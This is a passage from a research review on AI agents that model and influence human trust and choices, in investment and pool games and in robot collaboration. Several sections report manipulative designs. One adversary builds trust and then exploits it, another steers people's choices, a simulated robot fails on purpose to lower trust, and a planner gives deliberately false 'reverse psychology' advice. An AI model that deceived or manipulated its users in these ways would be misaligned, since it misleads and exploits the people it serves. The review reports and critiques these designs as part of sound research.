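Dezfouli and colleagues call their agent an adversary, even when its goal is benign. They trained it with deep Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning in which a second network estimates the total reward the agent can expect over the rest of the game if it makes each possible repayment. Training against people would have taken far too long, so they trained the adversary against the imitation network, which no longer changed. In each round, the adversary received the imitation network's internal state and predicted probabilities, the latest investment and the round number.

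When a real person plays, the person chooses the investments instead of the imitation network. The network only updates its internal state from those investments and the repayments the person receives, then passes the state to the adversary. The adversary can therefore treat two people differently if their histories differ.

The researchers trained two adversaries, MAX and FAIR. MAX's objective was its own earnings over the ten rounds, Σ(3x − y). FAIR received no reward until the end, and then a penalty equal to the gap between the two players' totals:

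−|Σ(3x − y) − Σ(20 − x + y)|.

Both adversaries used the same model of people, had the same information and repayment options, and learned by the same method. Comparing them is therefore a fairly direct test of what changing the objective does.

### What the two adversaries did

MAX played with 209 people. It started with high repayments and then cut them sharply, repaying nothing in the last round. If someone invested only about a fifth of their money in an early round, it repaid up to 75% of the tripled amount, or 2.25 times what they had put in. The agent in the earlier two-round example also treated the person well only while this could affect a later investment.

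FAIR played with 155 people. It repaid more, and people's investments rose over the rounds. At first it made large repayments to people who invested little, but later it repaid roughly in proportion to the investment. The table shows which repayment, y, would equalise earnings within one round for an investment of x. Setting the investor's earnings, 20 − x + y, equal to FAIR's, 3x − y, gives y = 2x − 10.

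| Investment | Tripled amount | Repayment for equal earnings | What each player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 (33%) | 20 |
| 15 | 45 | 20 (44%) | 25 |
| 20 | 60 | 30 (50%) | 30 |

If the person invests less than 5 units, the trustee earns less than they do, even if it repays nothing. A trustee whose goal is equal earnings therefore has a reason to encourage larger investments, and Dezfouli and colleagues conclude that FAIR encouraged them. Its generous early repayments show that it did not balance each round separately.

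Both adversaries achieved their goals with real people. MAX earned significantly more than FAIR or a trustee that repaid at random. The gap between the two players' earnings was significantly smaller with FAIR than with MAX or the random trustee. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than in simulation. The researchers suggest this may be because the people in the test differed from those in the training data.

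A larger gap does not necessarily mean that people lost money by investing. If a person invests a total of I units, the two players end up with 200 + 2I between them, so the person does better than someone who kept everything only if the trustee earns less than 2I. In Dezfouli and colleagues' simulations, versions of MAX trained with different settings earned roughly 260 to 300 units. If a trustee earned 280, the person would come out ahead only if they had invested more than 140 of their 200 units. In the last round, MAX repaid nothing, so people lost whatever they invested.

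FAIR's objective also has a weakness. It treats both players earning 15 the same as both earning 30, because the gap is zero in every row of the table. An investor who sends 10 units and gets 10 back gains nothing, while the trustee, which started with nothing, ends with 20. Equal earnings are better for the person than MAX's plan of taking as much as possible, but an agent could achieve them while keeping all the profit from the investment. An objective that counted the person's own earnings would rule this out.

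### How much the adversary relied on its model of people

Another experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues gives some idea of how much an accurate action model helps an agent like this. People repeatedly chose between two squares, each of which might give a reward. The adversary decided in advance which squares would give a reward on each turn. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, and its goal was to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

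It learned to place rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one and so unlikely to see the reward. Although both squares had the same number of rewards, 157 people chose the target 70% of the time on average.

The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple learning rule, and tested it against the network that imitated people. This adversary got the network to choose the target 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on human data. Much of the latter's success therefore came from predicting people in particular. Both figures come from simulation, but they show that predicting choices better can make an agent better at steering people against their interests.

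The same kind of model might help to detect such steering. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues use recurrent networks with only four hidden units to analyse how reward schedules change people's choices. They also propose a way to audit systems for schedules designed to steer those choices.

### A shared pool

Koster and colleagues reversed the roles. Their agent hands out money, and people decide how much to give back. Four players share a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, the agent, which players knew as the manager, offers each player an amount e. The player returns some part of it, c, and keeps the rest as earnings. Whatever players return grows by a factor of 1.4 before it goes back into the pool, so the pool in the next round is

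R′ = min(200, R − Σe + 1.4 Σc),

where both sums run over the four players. A pool that falls to zero never recovers. The researchers call the total that players keep the surplus.

Suppose the manager hands out a full pool of 200 units. To refill it, the players must together return 200 ÷ 1.4, or about 143 units. They can keep the other 57, about 14 each, or 29% of what they received. But any player can keep all 50 of their units and leave the others to refill the pool. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, shows a round in which two players returned nothing and the others returned 14 and 28. Those 42 units grew to 58.8, so the pool shrank by more than two thirds.

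The researchers first wrote some simple rules for the manager. An equal rule gives every player a quarter of the pool. A proportional rule divides the pool according to what each player returned in the last round. A general formula mixes the two:

e = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (player's last return ÷ everyone's last returns),

where w = 1 gives the equal rule, w = 0 the proportional rule and w = 0.5 a mixed rule.

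Each extreme has a problem. Under the equal rule, players who return nothing get as much as those who return a lot. Under the proportional rule, a player who returns nothing once gets nothing in the next round, so they have nothing to return and remain excluded for the rest of the game.

### Simulated players and the trained planner

Koster and colleagues recorded 537 games played under various rules and an early version of their agent, then trained recurrent networks on them to predict how much of an offer a player would return. In each round, a network received the four current offers, the four previous returns and the size of the pool. It used these and its memory of earlier rounds to predict which of ten equal ranges, from none of the offer to all of it, the player's return would fall in.

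They then trained the planner on games with four of these simulated players. It received the size of the pool and the previous round's offers and returns, and decided how to divide the pool between the players and a reserve. Its objective was the total surplus, Σ(e − c), over all four players and 40 rounds. The planner had no earnings of its own, so unlike MAX it had nothing to gain by treating players badly near the end.

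The simulated players were accurate enough for this purpose. The spread of outcomes in simulated games closely matched the spread in games with new people, including games run by the trained planner. Matching overall outcomes is a weaker test than predicting each person's next move, but it is more relevant to choosing between rules.

### What happened in the first experiment

In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups of four, with 40 groups under each of four managers. Players did not know that the game would last 40 rounds. The researchers paid them for their earnings up to a randomly chosen round, which discouraged them from planning around the end.

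The trained planner produced about two and a half times as much surplus as the proportional rule, the best of the simple rules. The table also gives the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It is 0 when all players earn the same and 0.75 when one player in a group of four earns everything.

| Manager | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players | Gini coefficient |
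|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rule | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed rule | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional rule | 60% | none | just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 65% | reported as 55% | just over 0.2 |

According to the paper, 65% of the planner's games lasted, and "55% of these" still had all four players. The 55% probably refers to all 40 of the planner's games, which gives exactly 22, because 55% of the 26 games that lasted is not a whole number.

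Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules mostly because players earned so little. Under equal treatment, cooperation usually collapsed because players kept too much and the pool ran out.

The proportional rule kept the pool going almost as often as the planner did, and the difference in how long the pool lasted was not statistically significant. But under the proportional rule, players dropped out one by one, often leaving a single person to maintain the pool. In simulations, Koster and colleagues found that a player left alone tended to return more than was needed to refill the pool. Any excess above the pool's 200-unit maximum is lost, which helps to explain why games in which the pool survived were less productive under the proportional rule.

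These results exclude the roughly 10% of games in which a player dropped out, so they may underestimate how much damage a disliked manager does.

### Short exclusions and generous offers

The planner often stopped giving money to players who had returned little. It usually withheld offers for one to five rounds, then made the player a more generous offer. This gave players a reason to contribute without permanently excluding them after one bad decision. Koster and colleagues compare this behavior to forgiving strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player punishes a partner who cheats but soon cooperates again.

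The planner also divided the pool more equally when it was large. When the pool was small, the planner gave more to players who were likely to replenish it. To check that the planner was responding to the pool's size, the researchers gave it false sizes in simulated games. When they reduced the reported size by 90%, the planner's offers were about as unequal as those of the proportional rule. When they increased the reported size, the offers became more equal.

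Koster and colleagues also looked at how offers were related to returns in earlier and later rounds. Under the proportional rule, an offer depends entirely on the player's last return. The planner's offers were most closely related to returns in the same round, and the researchers conclude that its generous offers coaxed people into contributing. Part of this relationship follows from the rules, since players can't return more than they receive. The planner's brief exclusions followed by larger offers are better evidence of a strategy for bringing people back in.

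However, some exclusions would have been hard for players to understand. The supplement to Koster and colleagues' preprint shows that the planner sometimes excluded people who had just returned a sizeable amount. Players could see everyone's offers and returns, but not the reason for an exclusion.

### A simpler rule that players preferred

The researchers then wrote a rule that copied what they thought made the planner successful. It uses the same formula as the simple rules, but w depends on the size of the pool:

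w = (R/200)²².

Koster and colleagues call this the interpolating rule. They chose the exponent, 22, because it gave the highest surplus with simulated players. Because the exponent is so large, the rule is almost entirely proportional unless the pool is nearly full. When the pool is at 200, w is 1 and everyone receives 50 units. At 190, w is about 0.32, and a player who returned nothing in the last round receives about 15. At 180, w is about 0.10 and the same player receives about 4. The rule therefore brings excluded players back when there is enough money for them to take part properly.

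In a second experiment, with 40 groups under each manager, the interpolating rule and the trained planner both produced more surplus than the proportional rule. Their surpluses did not differ significantly, and the interpolating rule produced less inequality than either alternative. Simulations had predicted that this new rule would do well, although the simulated players had never been trained on games that used it.

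The researchers trained new simulated players on 990 games, including games with the first planner and the interpolating rule, and used these players to train a second planner. In a third experiment, 80 groups played with this planner and 80 with the interpolating rule. The planner produced significantly more surplus, and the interpolating rule again produced less inequality.

After the second and third experiments, players rated eight statements about their manager on a five-point scale. They clearly preferred the interpolating rule to the trained planner. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging them and others to contribute, and they were more willing to play with it again.

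The researchers told players with the interpolating rule that it would give to everyone when the pool was large and favour those who had returned the most when it was small. They told players with the planner only that it aimed to make offers so that all players earned as much as possible. Players might therefore have preferred the rule itself, having an explanation, or both. An experiment could separate these possibilities by telling some players with the interpolating rule only its goal. The trained planner would be harder to explain accurately, which is one reason the researchers wrote the simpler rule.

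### Does the planner keep working?

A policy that people dislike might stop working once they know it well. The fourth experiment gives some evidence on this. Eighty new groups each played three games in a row, half with the second planner and half with the proportional rule. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

The researchers explained the dilemma in detail to players under the proportional rule, telling them that the pool could last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer, that one player could earn more by keeping a larger share, and that the pool would shrink if everyone did so. Even so, the planner produced more surplus in all three games. Its surplus rose from the first game to the third, while the proportional rule's fell.

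In this experiment, the planner did not lose people's cooperation as they gained experience with it. But the players could not choose another manager, and someone who dislikes a manager but cannot leave may still contribute because contributing pays. If players could move to a competing pool with a different manager, their stated wish to play with the interpolating rule again might affect how much money each manager had. An agent that predicted only returns within the game would have no data on which manager players would choose.

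### Total earnings and people's opinions

One possible reason people preferred the manager that produced less money is that the planner maximised the group's total, while each player received only their own share. Suppose that one manager gives four players 100 units each and another gives them 200, 90, 90 and 60. The second produces 10% more in total, but three of the four players earn less, and they would prefer the first if they judged managers only by their own earnings.

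The interpolating rule did divide earnings more equally, which points in this direction. But we can't tell from this how much of the preference came from people's own earnings, how much from a concern for fairness, and how much from the explanation. Comparing ratings from people who earned the same amount under different managers would help separate the effect of their own earnings from the other two.

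In simulations, Koster and colleagues also added a penalty for inequality to the planner's objective. As they increased the penalty's weight, earnings became more equal and the total surplus fell. A designer could use this penalty to make a planner more like the rule that people preferred, without predicting anyone's attitude. But the researchers did not test these planners with people, so it is not known whether players would have liked them better.

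Using ratings as the objective would carry the opposite risk. People can more easily judge whether a manager seems fair and understandable than how much they would have earned under a different one. A manager trained only on the questionnaire might learn to make offers that look fair in each round while letting the pool shrink. The same research group had previously trained an allocation rule to win votes, and Koster and colleagues describe the move from votes to the players' collective earnings as an improvement.

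### The effect of the objective

The pool experiment and the investment game differ in too many ways for a comparison of their results to isolate the effect of the agent's objective. In the pool experiment the agent gives money to four players, while in the investment game it receives money from one. MAX also had information about which round was last. Comparing MAX with FAIR shows the effect of the objective much more clearly, because they had the same model of people and differed only in what they maximised. MAX built up trust and then took advantage of it, while FAIR brought its own earnings and the player's closer together.

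In the pool experiment, a planner without an attitude model kept cooperation from collapsing, in a game where simple rules often fail to keep everyone involved. The planner was rewarded for what people earned over many rounds, and it learned from their choices alone when to withhold money and when to offer more.

Neither study tested whether an attitude model would have improved these results. Koster and colleagues had some data for one, since 1,120 people in the analysed groups of the second and third experiments rated a manager. But the ratings covered only four managers, and people gave their ratings after the game, so they would have been little help in predicting how a player felt during it. A model trained on them might still have learned which kind of manager people would choose to play with again, which the record of what players returned does not show.

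## A table-clearing robot that estimates its partner's trust

*Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the trust-POMDP, a planning model in which the hidden state is a person's trust in the robot. People who worked with a table-clearing robot rated their trust in it after every move, whereas players in the pool experiments rated their manager only after the game. The researchers used the trust ratings to build the robot's planner. Their longer paper, *Trust-Aware Decision Making*, adds a robot that can fail.

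### The task

A robot arm and a person clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or intervenes and moves the object themselves. The team's points depend on the object and the outcome.

| What happens | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
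| The robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The person and the robot share this score, so they gain and lose points together. To get the highest average score, the person should let the robot take the can if its chance of success is above two thirds, and the glass if the chance is above three quarters. They can always let it try a bottle, because a failed attempt doesn't lose any points.

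### A rating after every move

To learn how people respond, Chen and colleagues recruited 231 people online and kept the data of 222. Each person watched a video of the robot reaching for an object, chose whether to intervene, and then watched a video of the result. Before the first object and after each one, they answered four questions from a questionnaire that Muir had developed for operators of automatic controllers. The questions ask:

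- how far the person can predict the robot's behaviour from moment to moment
- how far they can count on it to do its job
- how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations in the future
- how much they trust it overall

The trust rating is the average of the four answers, on a scale from 1 to 7. All four questions are about the robot's ability and reliability, and none is about its honesty. Chen and colleagues assume that people will not expect the robot to deceive them.

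With five objects on the table, each person made five choices and gave six ratings, for a total of about 1,100 choices and 1,300 ratings. An attitude model usually has far fewer examples to learn from than an action model. Here the numbers were similar, but collecting that many ratings meant interrupting people after every move. The robot took the objects in a random or preset order and never reacted to the person, so the data show how people respond to moves the robot imposes.

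### How trust changes

The first learned part of the model predicts a person's new trust level, θ′, from the old one, θ, and the latest event, e:

θ′ ~ N(α_e θ + β_e, σ_e).

The person's new trust level follows a normal distribution with mean α_e θ + β_e and standard deviation σ_e, where θ is their trust before event e. Each event combines an object and an outcome, so α, β and σ take different values when the robot succeeds with a bottle than when the person intervenes as it reaches for the glass. The model treats each trust rating as the true trust level plus random error.

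On average, trust changes by β − (1 − α)θ. If α is below 1, a person who already trusts the robot gains less trust from a success and loses more from a failure. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in their data, and also found that trust stayed the same or fell slightly after an intervention.

They estimated the parameters with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that produces a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best one.

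### From trust to intervention

The second learned part has two steps. The first turns trust into the person's belief, b, that the robot will succeed with the object. The second turns this belief into the probability, P, that they let it try:

b = S(γθ + η)

P = S(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure)

Here S(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability. Each type of object has its own γ and η.

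For example, someone who thinks the robot has a 60% chance of succeeding with the glass expects 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9 = −1.8 points from letting it try, so they let it try with probability 0.14. At 90%, they expect +1.8 points and let it try with probability 0.86. For a bottle, the probabilities of letting it try at the same two levels of trust are 0.65 and 0.71. Trust therefore affects the person's decision much more when the robot reaches for the glass.

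Oddly, the formula predicts that even people who are certain the robot will succeed let it take a bottle with probability only S(1) = 0.73, compared with S(3) = 0.95 for the glass. This happens because the formula has no parameter for how strongly people respond to a point.

Chen and colleagues compared this model with a trust-free one in which b is fixed for each object. The trust-based model fitted the choices slightly better, with a log-likelihood of −153.37 compared with −156.40 (closer to zero is better). But it has three extra parameters, one γ for each type of object. A standard likelihood-ratio test would give a p-value of roughly 0.11, so the fit alone is weak evidence that trust helps to predict interventions.

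### One belief update

When the robot works with a new person, it does not see their ratings, so it keeps a probability for each of the seven trust levels and updates the probabilities after every move.

A version with two levels and invented numbers shows the steps. Suppose that people with low trust give the robot a 60% chance with any object, people with high trust give it 90%, and the robot initially considers the two levels equally likely. It reaches for the can. By the formula above, a person with low trust lets it continue with probability 0.40 and a person with high trust with probability 0.80. If the person lets it continue, the probability that their trust is high rises to

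0.5 × 0.80 ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.67.

If they intervene, it falls to 0.25.

The robot then updates its estimate to account for how the outcome affects the person's trust. Suppose it picks up the can successfully, and a success turns low trust into high trust half the time. The probability of high trust rises again, from 0.67 to 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.5 = 0.83.

### Why the robot starts with the bottles

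The same numbers show why the order of the objects matters. Suppose only a bottle and the glass are left, the robot always succeeds, and an intervention doesn't change trust.

| Order | Expected points from the bottle | Expected points from the glass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass, then bottle | 0.68 | 1.50 | 2.18 |
| Bottle, then glass | 0.68 | 1.85 | 2.53 |

People let the robot take the bottle about equally often in either order. But the average chance that they let it take the glass rises from 50% to 62% if it starts with the bottle, and to 69% if it has moved the bottle successfully. The robot therefore loses little by starting with the bottle, and doing so builds trust before it reaches for the glass, where trust matters most.

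### The experiments with people

In the experiments testing the planner with people, the robot always succeeded. It took the bottles first and the glass last, while a comparison robot took the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. Online, 101 people worked with the first robot and 100 with the second by watching videos, as in the data collection. In the laboratory, ten people worked with each robot in person.

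Teams with the trust-based robot scored significantly more in both experiments. Based on the reported statistics, the choice of robot accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores online and 38% in the laboratory, though the laboratory figure is imprecise because only 20 people took part. Scores were higher because people intervened less often. Online, they intervened 54% less often at the can and 31% less often at the glass. In the laboratory, they never intervened at the can and intervened 71% less often at the glass.

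Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two robots, even though people let the trust-based one do more. Chen and colleagues suggest this is partly because early successes raise trust more than later ones. People intervened more often with the comparison robot at the start, but when they did let it take the glass or the can early, it gained more trust. The trust-based robot improved the score by waiting until trust had grown before reaching for the glass.

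### What the comparison robot lacked

According to Chen and colleagues' description of their experiments, both robots maximised expected reward over the whole task, but the comparison robot used the trust-free model of the person. They also call the comparison robot myopic and say that it maximises short-term performance, which suggests, contrary to that description, that it did not plan as far ahead.

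Under that model, a person is equally likely to intervene at the glass whether it comes first or last. The order matters only because the planner discounts later rewards by 1% per step, which slightly favours taking the most valuable object first. Moving the glass from first to last would have lowered the points the comparison robot expected from it by only about 4%, and looking further ahead would not have changed the robot's plan.

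The comparison robot could not represent how earlier events affect later interventions. An action model that included the robot's past successes could have done this without a trust variable, since the trust-based robot received no ratings during the task and inferred trust from the same history. Even a fixed rule of taking the safest objects first might have done as well, because the robot never failed and the best order was simple. The experiments show that planning for the effect of early moves on later interventions helps, but not that it requires an attitude model.

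### Learning trust from interventions alone

A later study, *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), fitted a trust model without using ratings. People supervised a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves. The robot can try to collect an object or ask the person to collect it by remote control, and the person can interrupt an attempt. The team gets 3 points if the robot succeeds, 1 if it asks for help, 0 if the person interrupts and −4 if the robot fails.

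The researchers fitted a hidden state with two levels to data from 33 students, who each completed 71 trials. The fit used only the difficulty of each object, what the robot and the person did, and the outcome. The students also rated their trust after each shelf, and the estimated probability of the high level was generally higher when they reported more trust. The ratings weren't needed to fit the model, but without them there would have been little reason to call the hidden state trust. The comparison is weaker at the low end of the scale because nobody gave any of the three lowest ratings.

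The fitted model raises doubt about starting with easy objects. Low trust had an estimated probability of 1 of staying low after a success with an easy object. A success with a difficult object restored high trust with probability 0.64 (standard error 0.27), and asking for help with a difficult object restored it with probability 0.13 (standard error 0.17), so these two estimates are quite uncertain. Both studies' findings could still be right if easy successes build trust in an unfamiliar robot but do little to repair lost trust.

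The planner never asks for help with easy objects, and asks for help with difficult ones when the probability of high trust is below about 0.73. A planner that looked only one trial ahead would use almost the same threshold. The robot succeeds with 75% of difficult objects, so an uninterrupted attempt is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, compared with 1 for asking. Trying is therefore better if the person lets the robot continue with probability above 0.8. People did so with probability 0.94 when trust was high and 0.43 when it was low, so the overall probability exceeds 0.8 when the probability of high trust is above 0.725.

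The comparison policy used the average interruption rate and ignored the history. People interrupted 18.5% of attempts at difficult objects, so this policy valued an attempt at 1.02 points and never asked for help. Twenty new people worked with both policies, and the researchers analysed data from 18 of them. The median score was 84 with the trust-based policy and 69 with the comparison policy. Scores on a 14-item trust questionnaire averaged 50.7 and 44.9, respectively. Both differences were statistically significant.

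This is better evidence than the table-clearing experiments that tracking each person's trust helps, because the best action depended on how much that person trusted the robot. But the comparison policy again had no memory. A simple rule with memory, such as asking for help after recent failures and interruptions, might have achieved much of the gain.

Two smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), which tested only five people, a planner that estimated a person's trust and their engagement in a second task had a median score of 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that always attempted the object. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) reports that a planner that also dealt with mistaken beliefs about intentions and abilities raised team performance and trust.

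Planners like these can go wrong if they apply the same trust parameters to everyone. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted separate models to people supervising a robot and classified them by how their trust responded to its performance: 59.2% were ambivalent, 32.6% pessimistic and 8.2% optimistic. A single average model would fit the pessimistic and optimistic groups poorly.

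### Failing on purpose

The table-clearing robot's plan changes when it is likely to break the glass. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that fails with the glass 90% of the time. Letting this robot try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the team does better if the person intervenes. The robot therefore reaches for the glass first, when people trust it least and are most likely to stop it.

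The researchers then allowed the robot to fail deliberately with any object and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. Under the new plan, the robot starts with the can, partly to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person intervenes, their trust is probably low already, and the robot doesn't need to fail. If they let it continue, it deliberately fails with the bottles to lower their trust, then reaches for the glass.

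The lower reward for bottles makes this plan much easier to justify. Failing with three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass. At the original reward, it would lose up to 3 points and would have to make an intervention about 38 percentage points more likely.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that maximises trust itself. It starts with the glass because people are likely to intervene before they see it fail, and because a failure lowers trust less when trust is still low. The robot's objective includes a broken glass only through its effect on trust. Over 10,000 simulated runs of each plan, the trust-maximising robot averaged −1.65 and the score-maximising one −1.36. The difference is statistically significant but, judging by the reported test, scores varied by almost 5 points from run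 to run. Maximising trust slightly lowered the team's score in these simulations, mainly because high trust makes people less likely to stop a robot that is about to fail.

### Would people accept deliberate failure?

The researchers did not test deliberate failure with people, so they have no evidence of what anyone would think of it. One could defend it by arguing that the person wants the highest team score and would rather see a few dropped bottles than a broken glass. The objection is that someone who agrees to work towards a score has not agreed to be misled. The model treats trust as a single number covering every object, so the robot corrects the person's overconfidence about the glass by making them too pessimistic about the bottles. Muir's questions would measure the drop in trust but not whether the person minded the deception.

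*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows how similar behaviour can harm the person when the robot has its own goal. In one example, a robot and a person set a table, and each would rather the other carried the plates. If the person knows how little effort carrying takes for the robot, the robot carries four plates and gets a reward of 2.4, while the person gets 4. If the robot brings only one plate, a trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two more. The robot then gets 2.8 and the person 2.

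Losey and Sadigh also tested deliberately bad performance with ten people, who helped a robot balance a simulated pendulum. The robot's goals were to keep the pendulum upright and to get people to take part. In one condition it always helped, and in the other it began by unbalancing the pendulum. This made people take part more, but the pendulum spent less time upright. People also agreed less that the robot wanted the pendulum upright, averaging 3.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.60 when it always helped. They felt about equally sure in both conditions that they understood the robot, so many were confident in a mistaken view of its goals. The survey had no question about whether they objected.

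Other experiments suggest that the timing and number of failures would matter. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people watched videos of a robot and bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Different failures damaged its perceived reliability by different amounts, and later successes restored it. A robot that failed on purpose would therefore have to do so shortly before reaching for the glass, without a success in between. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a delivery task rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success and fell to 57.0 after a failure. People became less willing to give the robot work again after as few as two errors, and the table-clearing robot might fail with three bottles. Its planner does not account for this reluctance, because in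 its model people cannot stop working with the robot.

Honest ways of lowering trust may work just as well. Chen and colleagues consider failure partly because their robot arm cannot talk and the task gives it no way to leave the glass to the person. The grocery robot can leave difficult objects to the person by asking for help, and people trusted it more when it asked selectively. A robot could also explain its limits, and a planning model can account for how it words the explanation. For example, *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes the robot's message after a failure as one of the factors that change hidden trust.

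A fair test would compare a robot that fails deliberately with one that warns people about the glass. Afterwards, the researchers would tell people what the first robot had done and ask whether they would work with it again. People who know that the robot fails on purpose may also react differently the next time, because they would no longer take a dropped bottle as a sign of clumsiness.

### Trust as a requirement in route planning

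*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to a self-driving car that chooses its route through a town. At each incident, such as a pedestrian crossing or an oncoming truck, the driver can take over. Trust again has seven levels based on Muir's scale, and the trust model was fitted to data from an earlier online study with 100 people.

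The car's objective includes trust directly. In one task, it has to visit three junctions in order without letting the driver's trust fall to the lowest level. When it arrives, the probability that trust is 6 or 7 must also be at least 50%. The planner chooses the route most likely to satisfy all these conditions.

Twenty-one people did two such tasks in a driving simulator, each once with the planned route and once with the shortest one, and recorded their trust with buttons on the steering wheel. The planned routes met the conditions on 85% of trips and the shortest routes on 77.5%. These percentages correspond to 34 and 31 trips out of 40, although 21 drivers would make 42 trips of each kind. Average trust was 4.60 on the planned routes and 4.39 on the shortest ones. Both differences are small, and the paper reports no significance tests for them. The shortest routes were also chosen for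 a different objective, so the comparison does not show how much predicting trust helped.

### When a trusted robot gets less done

The table-clearing simulations suggest that maximising trust can lower performance. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, found a similar conflict between trust and performance with real people, though for a different reason. Thirty people in a driving simulator encountered a robot car trying to merge into their lane, 20 times with each of three versions of its planner.

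The planner estimates how far the driver expects the car to give way. Part of the quantity it minimises is

β × (cost of losing influence) + (1 − β) × (cost of losing trust).

The influence cost is high when the driver is sure what the car will do, especially if they expect it to yield, while the trust cost is high when the driver is unsure. So "trust" in the planner mostly means how predictable the car is to the driver, rather than a forecast of the driver's rating.

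One version always minimised the trust cost and another always minimised the influence cost. A third switched between the two, minimising the influence cost if fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded or if the driver seemed to expect it to yield. All three used the same model of the driver, so comparing them tests the effect of the objective, as the earlier comparison of MAX with FAIR did.

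| Planner | Median trust (1–7) | Median comfort (1–7) | What drivers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust only | 5 | 5 | Gave way least, and less over time |
| Switching | 3 | 4 | Gave way more |
| Influence only | 2 | 2 | Gave way more |

Drivers trusted the predictable car most, but they learned that it would yield and took advantage of it. Mun and colleagues found that drivers gave way significantly more to the switching planner than to the trust-only planner, with no significant difference between the switching and influence-only planners. People also trusted the switching planner more than the influence-only one, though its median trust rating was still below the midpoint of the scale.

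The person and robot clearing the table shared a score, while these drivers had no reason to want the robot car to merge. High trust was a problem in both cases, because people at the table didn't stop the robot when it was about to make a mistake, and drivers could rely on the car to let them go first.

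## Robots that manipulate a person whose trust is low

The simulated table-clearing robot failed on purpose to lower a person's trust, so that the person would stop it from breaking the glass. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that instead gives bad advice to people whose trust is already low, on the assumption that they will do the opposite. The simulations had no human participants, and later experiments by the same research group give reason to doubt the assumption.

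### The search mission

In the simulation, a person and a robot search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site, then recommends either wearing protective gear or going in without it. The gear protects against injury but takes time to put on. The person has only a rough estimate of the danger from earlier intelligence. They share a task reward with the robot, which is minus the combined cost of injury and lost time:

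| | With gear | Without gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

Trust follows a beta distribution with a mean of α ÷ (α + β), where α stands for good experiences with the robot and β for bad ones. A recommendation that matches what is at the site adds 10 to α, and one that doesn't adds 20 to β, because failures usually affect trust more than successes do. If α is 50 and β is 100, mean trust is 0.33. A correct recommendation raises it to 60 ÷ 160 = 0.38, and a wrong one lowers it to 50 ÷ 170 = 0.29.

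Guo and colleagues compare two models of how trust affects behaviour. In both, the person follows the advice with a probability equal to expected trust, t. The models differ in what the person does the rest of the time:

- In the reverse psychology model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.
- In the disuse model, they ignore the advice and use their own estimate. If they think there is a 20% chance of a threat, they wear the gear with probability 0.2.

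### Why misleading advice pays

Suppose the robot's scan indicates a 6% chance of a threat. The person then loses about 12 points on average by going in without gear and about 51 by wearing it, so they should go in without it.

If trust is 0.33 and the robot honestly recommends going in without gear, a person who fits the reverse psychology model does so only a third of the time, and the average loss is about 38 points. If the robot recommends the gear instead, the person goes in without it two thirds of the time, and the average loss is about 25 points. Misleading advice therefore reduces the average loss by about 13 points. In general, the reduction is (1 − 2t) × 38, where t is the level of trust, so misleading advice helps whenever trust is below 0.5.

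The bad advice will probably turn out to be wrong, which lowers trust to 0.29. Under this assumption, the drop in trust helps the planner because the person will more reliably do the opposite of what it advises at the next site. Guo and colleagues found that the planner assigns about the same value to very low trust as to very high trust, since both make the person easy to steer.

The planner even misleads people whose trust is slightly above 0.5. With α and β both at 100, a correct recommendation raises trust from 0.50 to 0.52 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.45, so bad advice makes the person predictable faster. At the last site this reason no longer applies, and the planner misleads only people whose trust is below 0.5.

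In the disuse model, the same misleading advice loses about 13 more points than honest advice when the person's own estimate of the danger is 20%, because they go in without gear 53% of the time instead of 87%. Honest advice always raises the probability of the better choice by exactly t, and the planner never manipulates the person.

However, the planner assigned a higher value to low trust when the researchers had it treat the person's estimate as the accurate one, because people with low trust would rely on their own judgement.

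### A reward for gaining trust

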